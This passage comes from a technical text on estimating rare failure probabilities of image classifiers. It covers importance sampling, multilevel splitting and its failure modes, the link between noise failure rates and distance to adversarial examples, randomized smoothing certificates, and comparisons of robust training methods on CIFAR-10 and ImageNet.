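When the score is below zero, the slope of $V$ pushes the sample towards failure, while the other term pulls it towards more probable perturbations. The finite time steps make the total energy $H = U + \lVert P\rVert^2/2$ drift slightly, so the program corrects for this by accepting the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$. With $L = 1$ the method is called *Langevin* sampling.

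### How much the gradient helps

Tit and colleagues first used a linear score, for which the exact failure probability is known, and ran each method 200 times with up to 1,024 samples. They counted every gradient as two network calls. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the gradient-guided methods had smaller errors than the others when calls were few, but this advantage disappeared as the number of calls grew. At $10^{-12}$, they were clearly better even with many calls. The smooth method did badly at $10^{-12}$ when it used random moves instead of gradient-guided ones, so the gain comes from the gradient and not from the smooth weighting.

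On an MNIST network with uniform pixel noise of up to 0.15, Webb and colleagues' splitting program needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the reference probability. With Hamiltonian moves, 10 were enough, and the results varied much less from run to run. Langevin moves came close with 5, or about 10 calls per sample at each value of $\beta$. The saving is smaller than these figures suggest because of the extra steps in $\beta$. The reference value came from a run of the Hamiltonian method itself, with 4,096 samples and 200 moves. There is stronger evidence for that value in the other methods' results, which approached it as their settings increased.

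The tests on larger networks covered one ImageNet photograph for MobileNetV2 and one for ResNet18, with 50 runs per setting. Splitting tended to give lower estimates than the gradient-guided methods on MobileNetV2, and it returned zero on ResNet18 even at its largest settings. Two photographs are too few to show how large the gradient-guided methods' advantage usually is. The gradient is probably less useful for rotations and shifts, since gradient search did worse on them than ten random guesses.

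### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* does without stages. The program draws perturbations from a different distribution, with density $r$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s(x_{\delta_i}) \ge 0]\,\frac{q(\delta_i)}{r(\delta_i)}, \qquad \delta_i \sim r.$$

Suppose rotation angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the classifier fails at every angle $\theta$ above 25 degrees. The true failure probability is $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. The tester moves the center of the distribution to 25 degrees, so that half of all draws cause failures on average, and each draw's weight is $e^{12.5-\theta}$. Four draws might give 22, 25.5, 27 and 31 degrees. The classifier doesn't fail at 22 degrees, so that draw counts as zero. The others have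 weights of $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$, $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-9}$. The average of all four is $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is within a factor of 2.5 of the true probability. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

The ideal choice of $r$ is the original distribution restricted to the failure set. Every weight then equals $p(x)$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. As Beh, Morio and colleagues (2025) note in *Affine invariant interacting Langevin dynamics in Markov chain importance sampling*, nobody can use this distribution directly, because its formula contains the unknown $p(x)$. They approximate it in three steps: move a group of samples towards it by MCMC, fit a distribution to them, and draw fresh independent samples from the fit for the final estimate. The moves are Langevin steps that adapt to the spread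 of the whole group. Since these need a gradient, Beh and colleagues replace the indicator of failure with a smooth curve, which in terms of the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s+\mu)/\sigma}},$$

where the small offset $\mu$ vanishes along with $\sigma$. A small $\sigma$ gives a distribution close to the ideal one but hard to sample, while a large $\sigma$ makes sampling easier and the final weights more uneven. They demonstrate this trade-off on standard problems from reliability engineering, not on image classifiers.

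Fitting a distribution is risky when there are thousands of pixel values, because the weight of a perturbation is a product with one factor per value. Suppose the only error in the fit is that the noise in every value is 10% too wide. With three values, the weights have a relative standard deviation of 22%, which is harmless. With 3,072 values, a typical weight is about $10^{-13}$, although the average weight is still exactly 1. The average depends on draws that almost never occur, so practically every run would greatly underestimate the probability.

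### Using an adversarial search to place the center

Moving the center of the sampling distribution without changing its width avoids this problem, because the spread of the weights then depends on the distance moved and not on the number of pixels. The best center is usually the most probable failure, which for normal noise is the failure closest to the original image. Adversarial attacks search for a very similar point. Tit and Furon (2024) use attacks to choose the center in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, and report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

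The center has to be accurate. In the rotation example, the nearest failure is five standard deviations from the original. Suppose the noise also includes many values that don't affect the score, and the attack returns a point that is off by a total of three standard deviations in those values. The number of draws needed for a 10% error then rises from 570 to 5.4 million. Three standard deviations is small compared with 55, the typical length of a list of 3,072 standard normal numbers.

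A second failure region causes a different problem. Suppose the classifier also fails below −25 degrees, which doubles the true probability to $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$. Draws centered at +25 degrees practically never land there, so every run still gives about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If one did, its weight would be at least $10^{16}$ and would ruin the estimate. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches for all the centers. It finds the most probable failure exactly, by solving an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It then excludes the half-space beyond that point, searches the rest for the next most probable failure, and repeats until no failures remain. Samples are drawn from an equal mixture of normal distributions centered at the points found.

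Bai and colleagues prove that the relative variance of this estimator grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while the failure probability shrinks exponentially. The proof requires a piecewise linear network and noise that is normal or a mixture of normals. The search is about as hard as formal verification, since each round has to find the best failure or prove that none is left. The method is therefore realistic only for small networks.

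Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the damage from a missed region by drawing a share $1-\lambda$ of the samples from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\lambda)$. This cap gives an upper bound on $p$ for a finite number of draws, valid with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)},$$

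where $\hat v$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, the gap between bound and true value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for the exact binomial bound.

The bound works poorly for very rare failures, however, because its last term doesn't depend on how well $r$ is chosen. With half the draws from each distribution and 95% confidence, that term is about $17/N$. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ would therefore take at least 17 million draws, while plain sampling can show it with 3 million if none of them fails. Even with an ideal $r$, the new bound is tighter only after roughly $100/p$ draws, enough for plain sampling to produce about a hundred failures.

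### Ten runs that agree on the wrong answer

Splitting can miss a failure region just as easily and still give a result that looks precise. Suppose a sign tilts and blurs at random. The score rises steadily as the sign tilts to the right, and the failures at the far right have a total probability of $10^{-8}$. The classifier also fails in a small pocket, at one combination of leftward tilt and blur, with probability $10^{-5}$, so the true $p(x)$ is just over $10^{-5}$. The score stays low up to the edge of this pocket.

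A tester runs splitting with $N = 1{,}000$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $M = 1{,}000$. In 99% of runs, none of the first thousand draws lands in the pocket. The samples then climb to the right and can't cross back to reach the pocket, because the scores in between are below the current level. After eight levels the estimate is about $10^{-8}$, with an ideal relative error of 27%. Ten such runs might give values between $0.6 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$, and their average would have a standard error of about 8%. But there is a 90% chance that all ten runs miss the pocket, which would make all ten estimates about a thousand times too low.

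In the remaining 1% of runs, one early draw lands in the pocket. It has the highest score, so it survives and multiplies to ten copies after the first level and a hundred after the second. The third level is then zero, and the program reports $0.1^3 = 10^{-3}$, which is a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The estimator is correct on average, yet almost every run is badly wrong.

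*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) shows the same pattern on a piecewise linear test function, using subset simulation, the engineering name for multilevel splitting. The score draws the samples away from the most probable failures and towards less likely ones. The program then stops normally but severely underestimates the probability. A plot of 100 repeated estimates has two separate peaks. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on testing self-driving cars, calls this kind of underestimation dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

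Milder underestimation can occur without a hidden region, because of the same skew that made most two-sample runs of the last particle algorithm come out too low. Suppose an estimator is correct on average, its values follow a lognormal distribution and its relative standard error is 300%. About 78% of runs then come out too low, and the median is about a third of the true value. Tit and colleagues attribute the tendency towards underestimates to this skew. It also affects their plots for MNIST and ImageNet, which average the logarithm of the estimates. In the lognormal example, this would give a result about three times too low, even though the estimator is unbiased. A single zero among 50 runs would make the average logarithm minus infinity, as happened to splitting at one setting on MobileNetV2. Testers who repeat a run should therefore average the estimated probabilities rather than their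 logarithms.

### Poor mixing and misleading scores

In splitting, if the MCMC moves don't separate the copies, a few early samples determine the result. In Tit and colleagues' MNIST test, splitting gave very low estimates with few moves, and the estimates rose steadily with more moves. An estimate that still changes when the tester doubles the number of moves isn't ready to use.

A stable estimate can still be wrong if the sampler can't move from one failure region to another. Friedli, Ginsbourger and colleagues studied this in *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023), using the *four-branch function*, a standard problem with two normally distributed inputs and four separate failure regions. They sampled from a distorted distribution chosen so that the score follows a target curve, then corrected for the distortion. The table gives the average of 50 runs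 for three target curves and for ordinary subset simulation, at two failure thresholds. The spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Method | Estimate when $p = 4.46 \times 10^{-3}$ | Spread | Estimate when $p \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-5}$ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target centered on the first threshold | $5.79 \times 10^{-3}$ | 47% | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 63% |
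| Target mostly beyond the first threshold | $8.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | 163% | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 109% |
| Broad target covering both | $4.97 \times 10^{-3}$ | 31% | $1.56 \times 10^{-5}$ | 53% |
| Subset simulation | $4.91 \times 10^{-3}$ | 36% | $1.36 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80% |

The second target curve partly leaves out the central area that connects the four regions, so samples don't move easily between them, and the first estimate is 18 times too high. With the first target curve, the average estimate at the rarer threshold is over 40 times too high, but the spread is smaller than that of subset simulation, whose average is only about 30% too high. Comparing the two methods by spread alone would therefore favor the less accurate one.

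Splitting also needs a score that leads samples towards the failures that matter. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) states the assumption that, as the level rises, the shape of the region above it continuously approaches the shape of the failure region. Otherwise the samples may head in the wrong direction, and *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) constructs examples where they do. A score based on the difference between two class outputs is not guaranteed to meet the continuity condition.

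*SCARCE* replaces the score with one learned from examples. On MNIST, Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a network to place failing and correctly classified images in separate regions of an internal space. A perturbed image scores higher the closer it lies to the failures. For comparison, a million plain random draws for each of 100 digits gave an average failure probability of 0.00403. The five best learned scores gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.0096.

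The researchers report that the learned scores reduced the error 400- to 500-fold, but much of that reduction comes from a weak baseline. They trace the conventional version's error to a badly set failure threshold, which produced false alarms on 70 of the 100 digits. Webb and colleagues' score has no such setting, because it reaches zero exactly where the classifier's answer changes. Plain sampling also needs only about 25,000 draws for a 10% error at this probability, so the test provides little evidence about rare failures. A learned score may also miss a type of failure that was absent from its training examples.

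*SCARCE* guarantees that, even if the program stops early, the estimate is at most $1/\delta$ times the probability it is meant to estimate, with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, that means at most 20 times too high. The guarantee requires that no level's estimate be too high on average. It doesn't limit underestimates, which are the more dangerous error in a safety claim. The runs that missed the pocket in the example above would easily satisfy the bound.

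### Checks

The easiest way to check an estimator is to run it on a problem with a known answer. For a linear score with normal noise, a formula gives the exact probability for any number of pixels. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) uses such a problem, with a true probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-10}$, and reports relatively accurate estimates over 100 runs. This tests whether the program is correct and its moves are long enough, but a linear score has only one failure region, and following the score leads directly to it. The four-branch function is harder, and *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) gives a reference value of $5.596 \times 10^{-9}$ for a stricter threshold. A tester can also plant a failure in the real classifier, by making the program treat a small region of known probability as an error, and check whether the estimator finds it.

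Repeating the run can also help, because occasionally one run finds a region the others missed. The tester shouldn't discard such a run as an outlier. In the pocket example, the rare result of $10^{-3}$ is the only sign of the real problem.

Comparing the estimate with plain sampling is more likely to expose the problem. Each splitting run in that example uses about 7 million network calls, but 300,000 plain draws, 4% of that number, would have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket at least once. Using as many calls for plain draws as for splitting therefore makes sense. Seven million draws without a failure would show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, whatever the shape of the failure set. A claim of $10^{-8}$ would still depend on splitting having found every important region. Testers can also raise the noise until failures are common enough for both methods to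 measure, as Webb and colleagues did, though agreement at that noise level doesn't rule out a missed region at lower noise.

Worst-case search can find failure regions that random draws miss. For tilt and blur, a fine enough grid would find the pocket. The tester can then check whether any of the failures collected by splitting lie near it. If none do, the estimate has left the pocket out. Rotations are likely to have separate failure regions, since Engstrom and colleagues found bands of failing angles.

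Adding the discovered failure to the starting samples would not fix the estimate, because one failure among a thousand samples counts as a probability of one in a thousand, and the result would again be about $10^{-3}$. A better approach is to center an importance sampling distribution on the failure and estimate the probability of the region around it. Apart from sampling error, that probability is a lower bound on $p(x)$, so a splitting estimate below it is too low. For pixel noise, an attack finds a failure near almost every image on an ordinarily trained network, and the region around that failure may have negligible probability, so the discovery alone doesn't discredit a small estimate.

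## What a failure probability says about the nearest failure, and the reverse

On an ordinarily trained network, gradient search finds a failure close to almost every image, even where random noise hardly ever causes one. If the failure set has a simple shape, a tester can use a formula to calculate the distance to the nearest failure from the failure probability $p(x)$, or $p(x)$ from the distance. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

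### A flat boundary

The simplest failure set is a *half-space*, which contains every image on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $r$ from the clean image, and every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $u$ be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight from the image to the boundary. A noise pattern $\varepsilon$ causes a failure exactly when it carries the image at least $r$ in this direction, i.e. when $u \cdot \varepsilon \ge r$. Movement in any other direction has no effect. Since $u \cdot \varepsilon$ is a sum of independent normal numbers whose squared weights add up to 1, it is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ as the normal cumulative distribution function, this gives

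$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to CIFAR-10. If 1% of noisy images fail at $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and the nearest failure is at distance 0.23 from the original image. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy image is at distance $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$, about 24 times as far as the nearest failure. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about one brightness step out of 255, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps.

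The number of pixel values affects only the length of the noise. If the image had three values, typical noise would have length 0.17, and the nearest failure would be farther away than a typical noisy image.

The formula also gives the failure probability $p$ from the distance. At noise level $\sigma = 0.1$, a failure at distance 0.5 is five standard deviations away, so $p$ is $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. Doubling $\sigma$ raises $p$ to 0.6%, and halving $\sigma$ lowers $p$ to about $8 \times 10^{-24}$.

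*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers perturbations that are mostly random but slightly adversarial, where an attacker searches for the worst combination of a few random directions. With a flat boundary and $n$ pixel values, the nearest failure among combinations of $m$ random directions is typically about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far away as the nearest failure overall. For 30 directions on a CIFAR-10 image the factor is about 10, so the nearest failure the attacker can find is at 2.3 instead of 0.23. A distance of 2.3 is still less than half the length of typical noise.

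### How flat are real boundaries?

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found, for each image, the noise level at which 1% of its noisy versions failed. They then used gradient search to look for the nearest failure, which the formula places at 2.33 times that noise level. Most results were close to this prediction, both for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The largest discrepancy was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the failures found were farther away than predicted. Gradient search gives only an upper limit on the true distance, so the larger distances could also result from the search working less well on this network.

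Individual images scatter more around the formula's predictions. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, 0.21% of noisy versions at $\sigma = 0.04$ were classified as "frog". The formula predicts a failure at distance 0.115 for that rate, and the search found one at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues give a prediction of 0.081, which would correspond to a rate of 2.1%.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions at $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The predicted distance was 0.246, and the search found a failure at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found "indri" at 0.024. The 0.1% rate counts only poodle errors, so it can't be used to predict the distance to an error of another class.

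*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) relaxes the assumption of a flat boundary. It assumes only that, near the image, the boundary lies between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to the image than the nearest failure and the other slightly farther away. For a typical boundary direction, noise must then be on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation to cause failures at a given rate.

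The formula contains one unknown constant, fitted on a linear classifier for handwritten digits. With the same constant, the formula accurately predicted the amount of uniform noise at which VGG-19, a much larger network, failed on 1.5% of draws, averaged over 200 ImageNet images. This is good evidence for the formula because the constant came from a different classifier and different images.

Franceschi and colleagues also tested noise that affects only bright pixels, as a rough model of shot noise. On 30,000 images, the ratio of noise length to worst-case distance mostly stayed between half and twice $\sqrt{n}$, as predicted. It could exceed that range for images with large white areas. They suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background, which makes the noise related to the direction of the boundary. Noise in real cameras also depends on brightness, so the formula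 for equal, independent noise may not be exact there.

### A guarantee for failure sets of any shape

Part of the link between noise and distance needs no assumption about the boundary. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* applies to a failure set of any shape. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ lands in the set with probability $p$, and $D$ is the distance from a random noisy image to its nearest failure, then for every $t \ge 0$

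$$P(D \le t) \ge \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t/\sigma\bigr).$$

When $p$ is below one half, the median of $D$ is therefore at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, with equality when the failure set is a half-space. If 1% of noisy images fail at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of a failure and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

This guarantee applies to typical noisy images, not to the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right on every image within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong on every image farther away. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has length greater than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so $p$ is again 1%. The nearest failure is 5.71 from the clean image instead of 0.23, but a typical noisy image is 5.54 from the clean image and so only 0.17 from a failure.

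Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure for five networks, drawing 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and running a 200-step search from each. The distances were already close to the limit, so moving failures much farther away would require a lower failure probability. For a median distance of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, $p$ can be at most 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise and tested it at $\sigma = 0.1$, where about 40% of test images failed on at least 0.1% of their noisy versions. For each of these images, at least half of the noisy versions lie within 0.31 of a failure.

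The inequality allows one strict inference from distance to probability. If at least half of the noisy images are at least 0.5 from any failure, $p$ is at most 3 in 10 million, whatever the shape of the failure set. An attack can't show that the images are that far from failure, because it gives only upper limits on distance. The tester would have to certify, for many noisy images, that no failure lies within 0.5.

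### From one nearby failure to a probability

We can infer almost nothing about $p$ from the nearest failure to the clean image unless we know the shape of the failure set. If the failure set is a single point at distance 0.5, $p$ is zero. If the classifier fails on everything beyond 0.5, $p$ is practically one, because nearly all noise on a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$ is longer than 5.

Small departures from flatness can also change $p$ substantially. If the boundary lies between two parallel planes at distances 0.45 and 0.55, then at $\sigma = 0.1$, $p$ can be anything from $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, a 180-fold range. A distance estimated from $p$ is much less sensitive to these departures. If $p$ is 1% and the boundary stays within 10% of the nearest distance, that distance is between 0.21 and 0.26.

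If an attack misses the nearest failure, the calculated probability is too low. For example, if the nearest failure is at distance 0.5 but the attack finds only one at 0.55, the formula gives a probability 15 times too small. Having several wrong classes can add to the error. An ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, and if each had a flat boundary at distance 0.5, the total failure probability could be up to 999 times that of a single boundary, or about 0.03%. An attack distance is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a small $p(x)$ by sampling.

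### Shifts and rotations

The contrast between 0.23 and 5.54 comes from having thousands of independent noise values. A perturbation made of two shifts and an angle has only three values. If these are normally distributed and measured in units of their standard deviations, a typical draw has length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. A flat boundary with $p = 1\%$ is 2.33 units away, farther than a typical draw, so a 1% failure rate does not imply an unexpectedly close failure here.

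The isoperimetric inequality still holds for normally distributed parameters, but it guarantees little. If the rotation angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 1% of rotations fail, the inequality guarantees only that half of all rotations are within 11.6 degrees of a failing angle. It does not apply directly to uniform distributions, which most rotation tests use.

With one parameter, a flat boundary means failure at every angle beyond some threshold on one side. Classifier B from the opening table fails beyond 15 degrees in either direction, with probability 0.0027 under the normal distribution. The formula gives 13.9 degrees for its nearest failure, which is fairly accurate. Classifier A fails only between 17.000 and 17.006 degrees, but the formula gives 23 degrees. A narrow band like this violates the half-space assumption, and Engstrom and colleagues found several separate bands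 of failing angles on real images.

The distance to the nearest failure can tell us more about the failure probability $p$ when there are few parameters. If the nearest failure is at distance $r$, then $p$ is at most the chance that a random perturbation has length at least $r$. For three normally distributed parameters and a failure five standard deviations away, this gives $p \le 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for any shape of failure set. With 3,072 values, the same argument gives only $p \le 1$.

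Distance measured in pixels doesn't show how close an image is to failure under natural perturbations. An image with no failure within a pixel distance of 0.5 may still fail when the camera tilts by two degrees.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* uses the link between noise and distance to build a classifier with a guarantee. It replaces a network with an averaged classifier, whose answer is the class that the network gives most often on noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an image can move before this answer can change. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ under Gaussian noise and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for all changes shorter than

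$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, so that the noise is now centered on $x + \delta$. The probability of class A falls most if the network gives A exactly on a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$ and lies ahead in that direction. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Even in this worst case, the new probability of A is

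$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\bigr),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof needs no assumption about the network, because it already allows for the worst possible one.

If the network classifies 99% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ correctly, the certified radius is 0.23, which means the averaged classifier has no failure within that distance of the clean image. In the flat-boundary example, 0.23 was the distance to the network's own nearest failure. Here the network may have failures much closer, and may even misclassify the clean image, since a single point has zero probability under the noise.

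The program can't compute $p_A$ exactly, so it samples:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on another 100,000 copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute an exact binomial lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise return no answer.

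The sample size limits the radius even for a perfect network. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993 and the radius is $3.8\sigma$. A radius of $4\sigma$ requires about 220,000 copies that all agree, and $5\sigma$ requires 24 million. Multilevel splitting is designed to estimate such small failure probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' method because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence.

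Raising $\sigma$ gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results for 500 ImageNet images, with the best noise level for each radius. They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

| Radius | Correct without perturbation | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
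| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each, but it doesn't cover ordinary rotations.

A car that relied on such a certificate would have to use the averaged classifier on the road. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classifying an image without certifying it requires fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for only 1%, but needed 100 times as many network calls.

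### Does training improve both?

Training a network to withstand random perturbations may do little for the worst case. Robey and colleagues designed *probabilistically robust learning* to protect an image against all but a small share $\rho$ of perturbations. For each training image, the program draws random perturbations, computes the loss for each and adjusts the network to lower the average of the worst share $\rho$. This average, the *conditional value at risk*, equals

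$$\min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ \ell - \alpha)\bigr]\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss under a random perturbation. The best $\alpha$ is the level that a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed. With $\rho = 1$ the program trains on the ordinary average, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches training on the worst case.

Robey and colleagues analyse a simple two-class problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball. For worst-case robustness, the decision boundary must be at least the ball's full radius away from an image. If 1% of perturbations may fail, the boundary needs to be only about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ radii away, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. For 3,072 values, that is about 4% of the radius. They prove that as $n$ grows, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a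 fixed share of perturbations vanishes, while the accuracy lost by requiring worst-case robustness does not. The weaker requirement gives little protection against an attack because it allows the boundary to be so close to the image.

Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Their network correctly classified 93.82% of clean images and 93.77% of images with random noise of up to 8/255 per value. Its failure probability under this noise was at most 1% on 88.55% of images, but it classified only 0.71% correctly under a gradient attack. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 84.38% of clean images and 84.15% of noisy ones. Its failure probability was at most 1% on 82.32% of images, and it classified 47.07% correctly under the attack.

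In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, 7 datasets and 10 architectures. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10. The attack took 20 steps. The last two columns show how often the network was still right under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per value, counting only images it classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Still right, noise 0.03 | Still right, noise 0.12 |
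|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 99.68% | 95.46% |
| Adversarial, six variants | 74.0–87.6% | 47.1–51.1% | 99.3–99.6% | 93.2–94.9% |

AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures. It achieves a good balance but takes 160 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 30 for standard adversarial training and 3 for training with random noise.

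In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved both average-case and worst-case robustness but lowered clean accuracy, while methods aimed at the average case kept more clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness to strong attacks. They conclude that average-case robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that separate methods may be largely unnecessary in practice.

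That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that each network gets wrong without noise. In a car, those errors endanger passengers just as much as errors caused by noise. If they count as failures, accuracy under noise is roughly the clean accuracy multiplied by the figure in the table. At noise of 0.03, this gives 93.3% for training on uniform noise, 92.6% for standard training and 83.5% for the usual form of adversarial training. At 0.12, adversarial training moves from last to first with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for training on uniform noise and 44.6% for standard training.

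By the same calculation, training on Gaussian noise gives 92.8% accuracy under uniform noise at 0.03 and 79.6% at 0.12, which beats adversarial training at the lower level and matches it at the higher one. Under strong Gaussian noise, adversarial training is more accurate, at 76.7% compared with 65.8%. Adversarial training therefore improves average-case accuracy under heavy noise, but under light noise the improvement is smaller than its loss of clean accuracy.

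The choice of images also explains much of the disagreement between PRBench and Robey and colleagues, because Robey and colleagues count clean errors as failures. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a possible inconsistency and report that 98.01% of the images the adversarially trained network classifies correctly meet the 1% limit. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 82.2%, close to Robey and colleagues' 82.32%. For Robey and colleagues' own method, the same correction gives 83.2%, well below their 88.55%, so that method did perform worse in PRBench.

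Training with noise can protect a network against attacks that are short enough compared with the noise. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-generated drawings to decide whether a curve crosses itself. Its accuracy was 98.75%, but an attack of length 0.15 reduced it to 12.86%. When the network was trained with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

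This attack is 1.9 noise standard deviations long. If the boundary were flat and at that distance, 3% of noisy images would fail, so the network didn't need an especially low failure probability to resist the attack. In PRBench, an attack that changes every value by 0.03 is 96 standard deviations long, measured against uniform noise of up to 0.03. To keep a flat boundary that far away, training would have to push the failure probability below $10^{-2000}$. Kindermans and Staats also found that protection weakened at higher resolution. When they doubled the height and width of the drawings and the length of the attack, accuracy fell to 88.52%.

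Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check claimed defences. If a defence moves failures farther from the input, failures under noise should usually become rarer too. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

The check can also reject a defence that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small changes but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Its decision boundary is far from flat, so the formula doesn't apply.

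Robustness to pixel noise doesn't always carry over to other everyday changes. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one on random rotations and shifts. Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table covers three of the networks, omitting one trained on stronger noise. Accuracy is averaged over all five levels, except that accuracy for contrast and fog is for the most severe level only.

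| Training | All 15 types | Speckle noise | Glass blur | Motion blur | Severe contrast change | Severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
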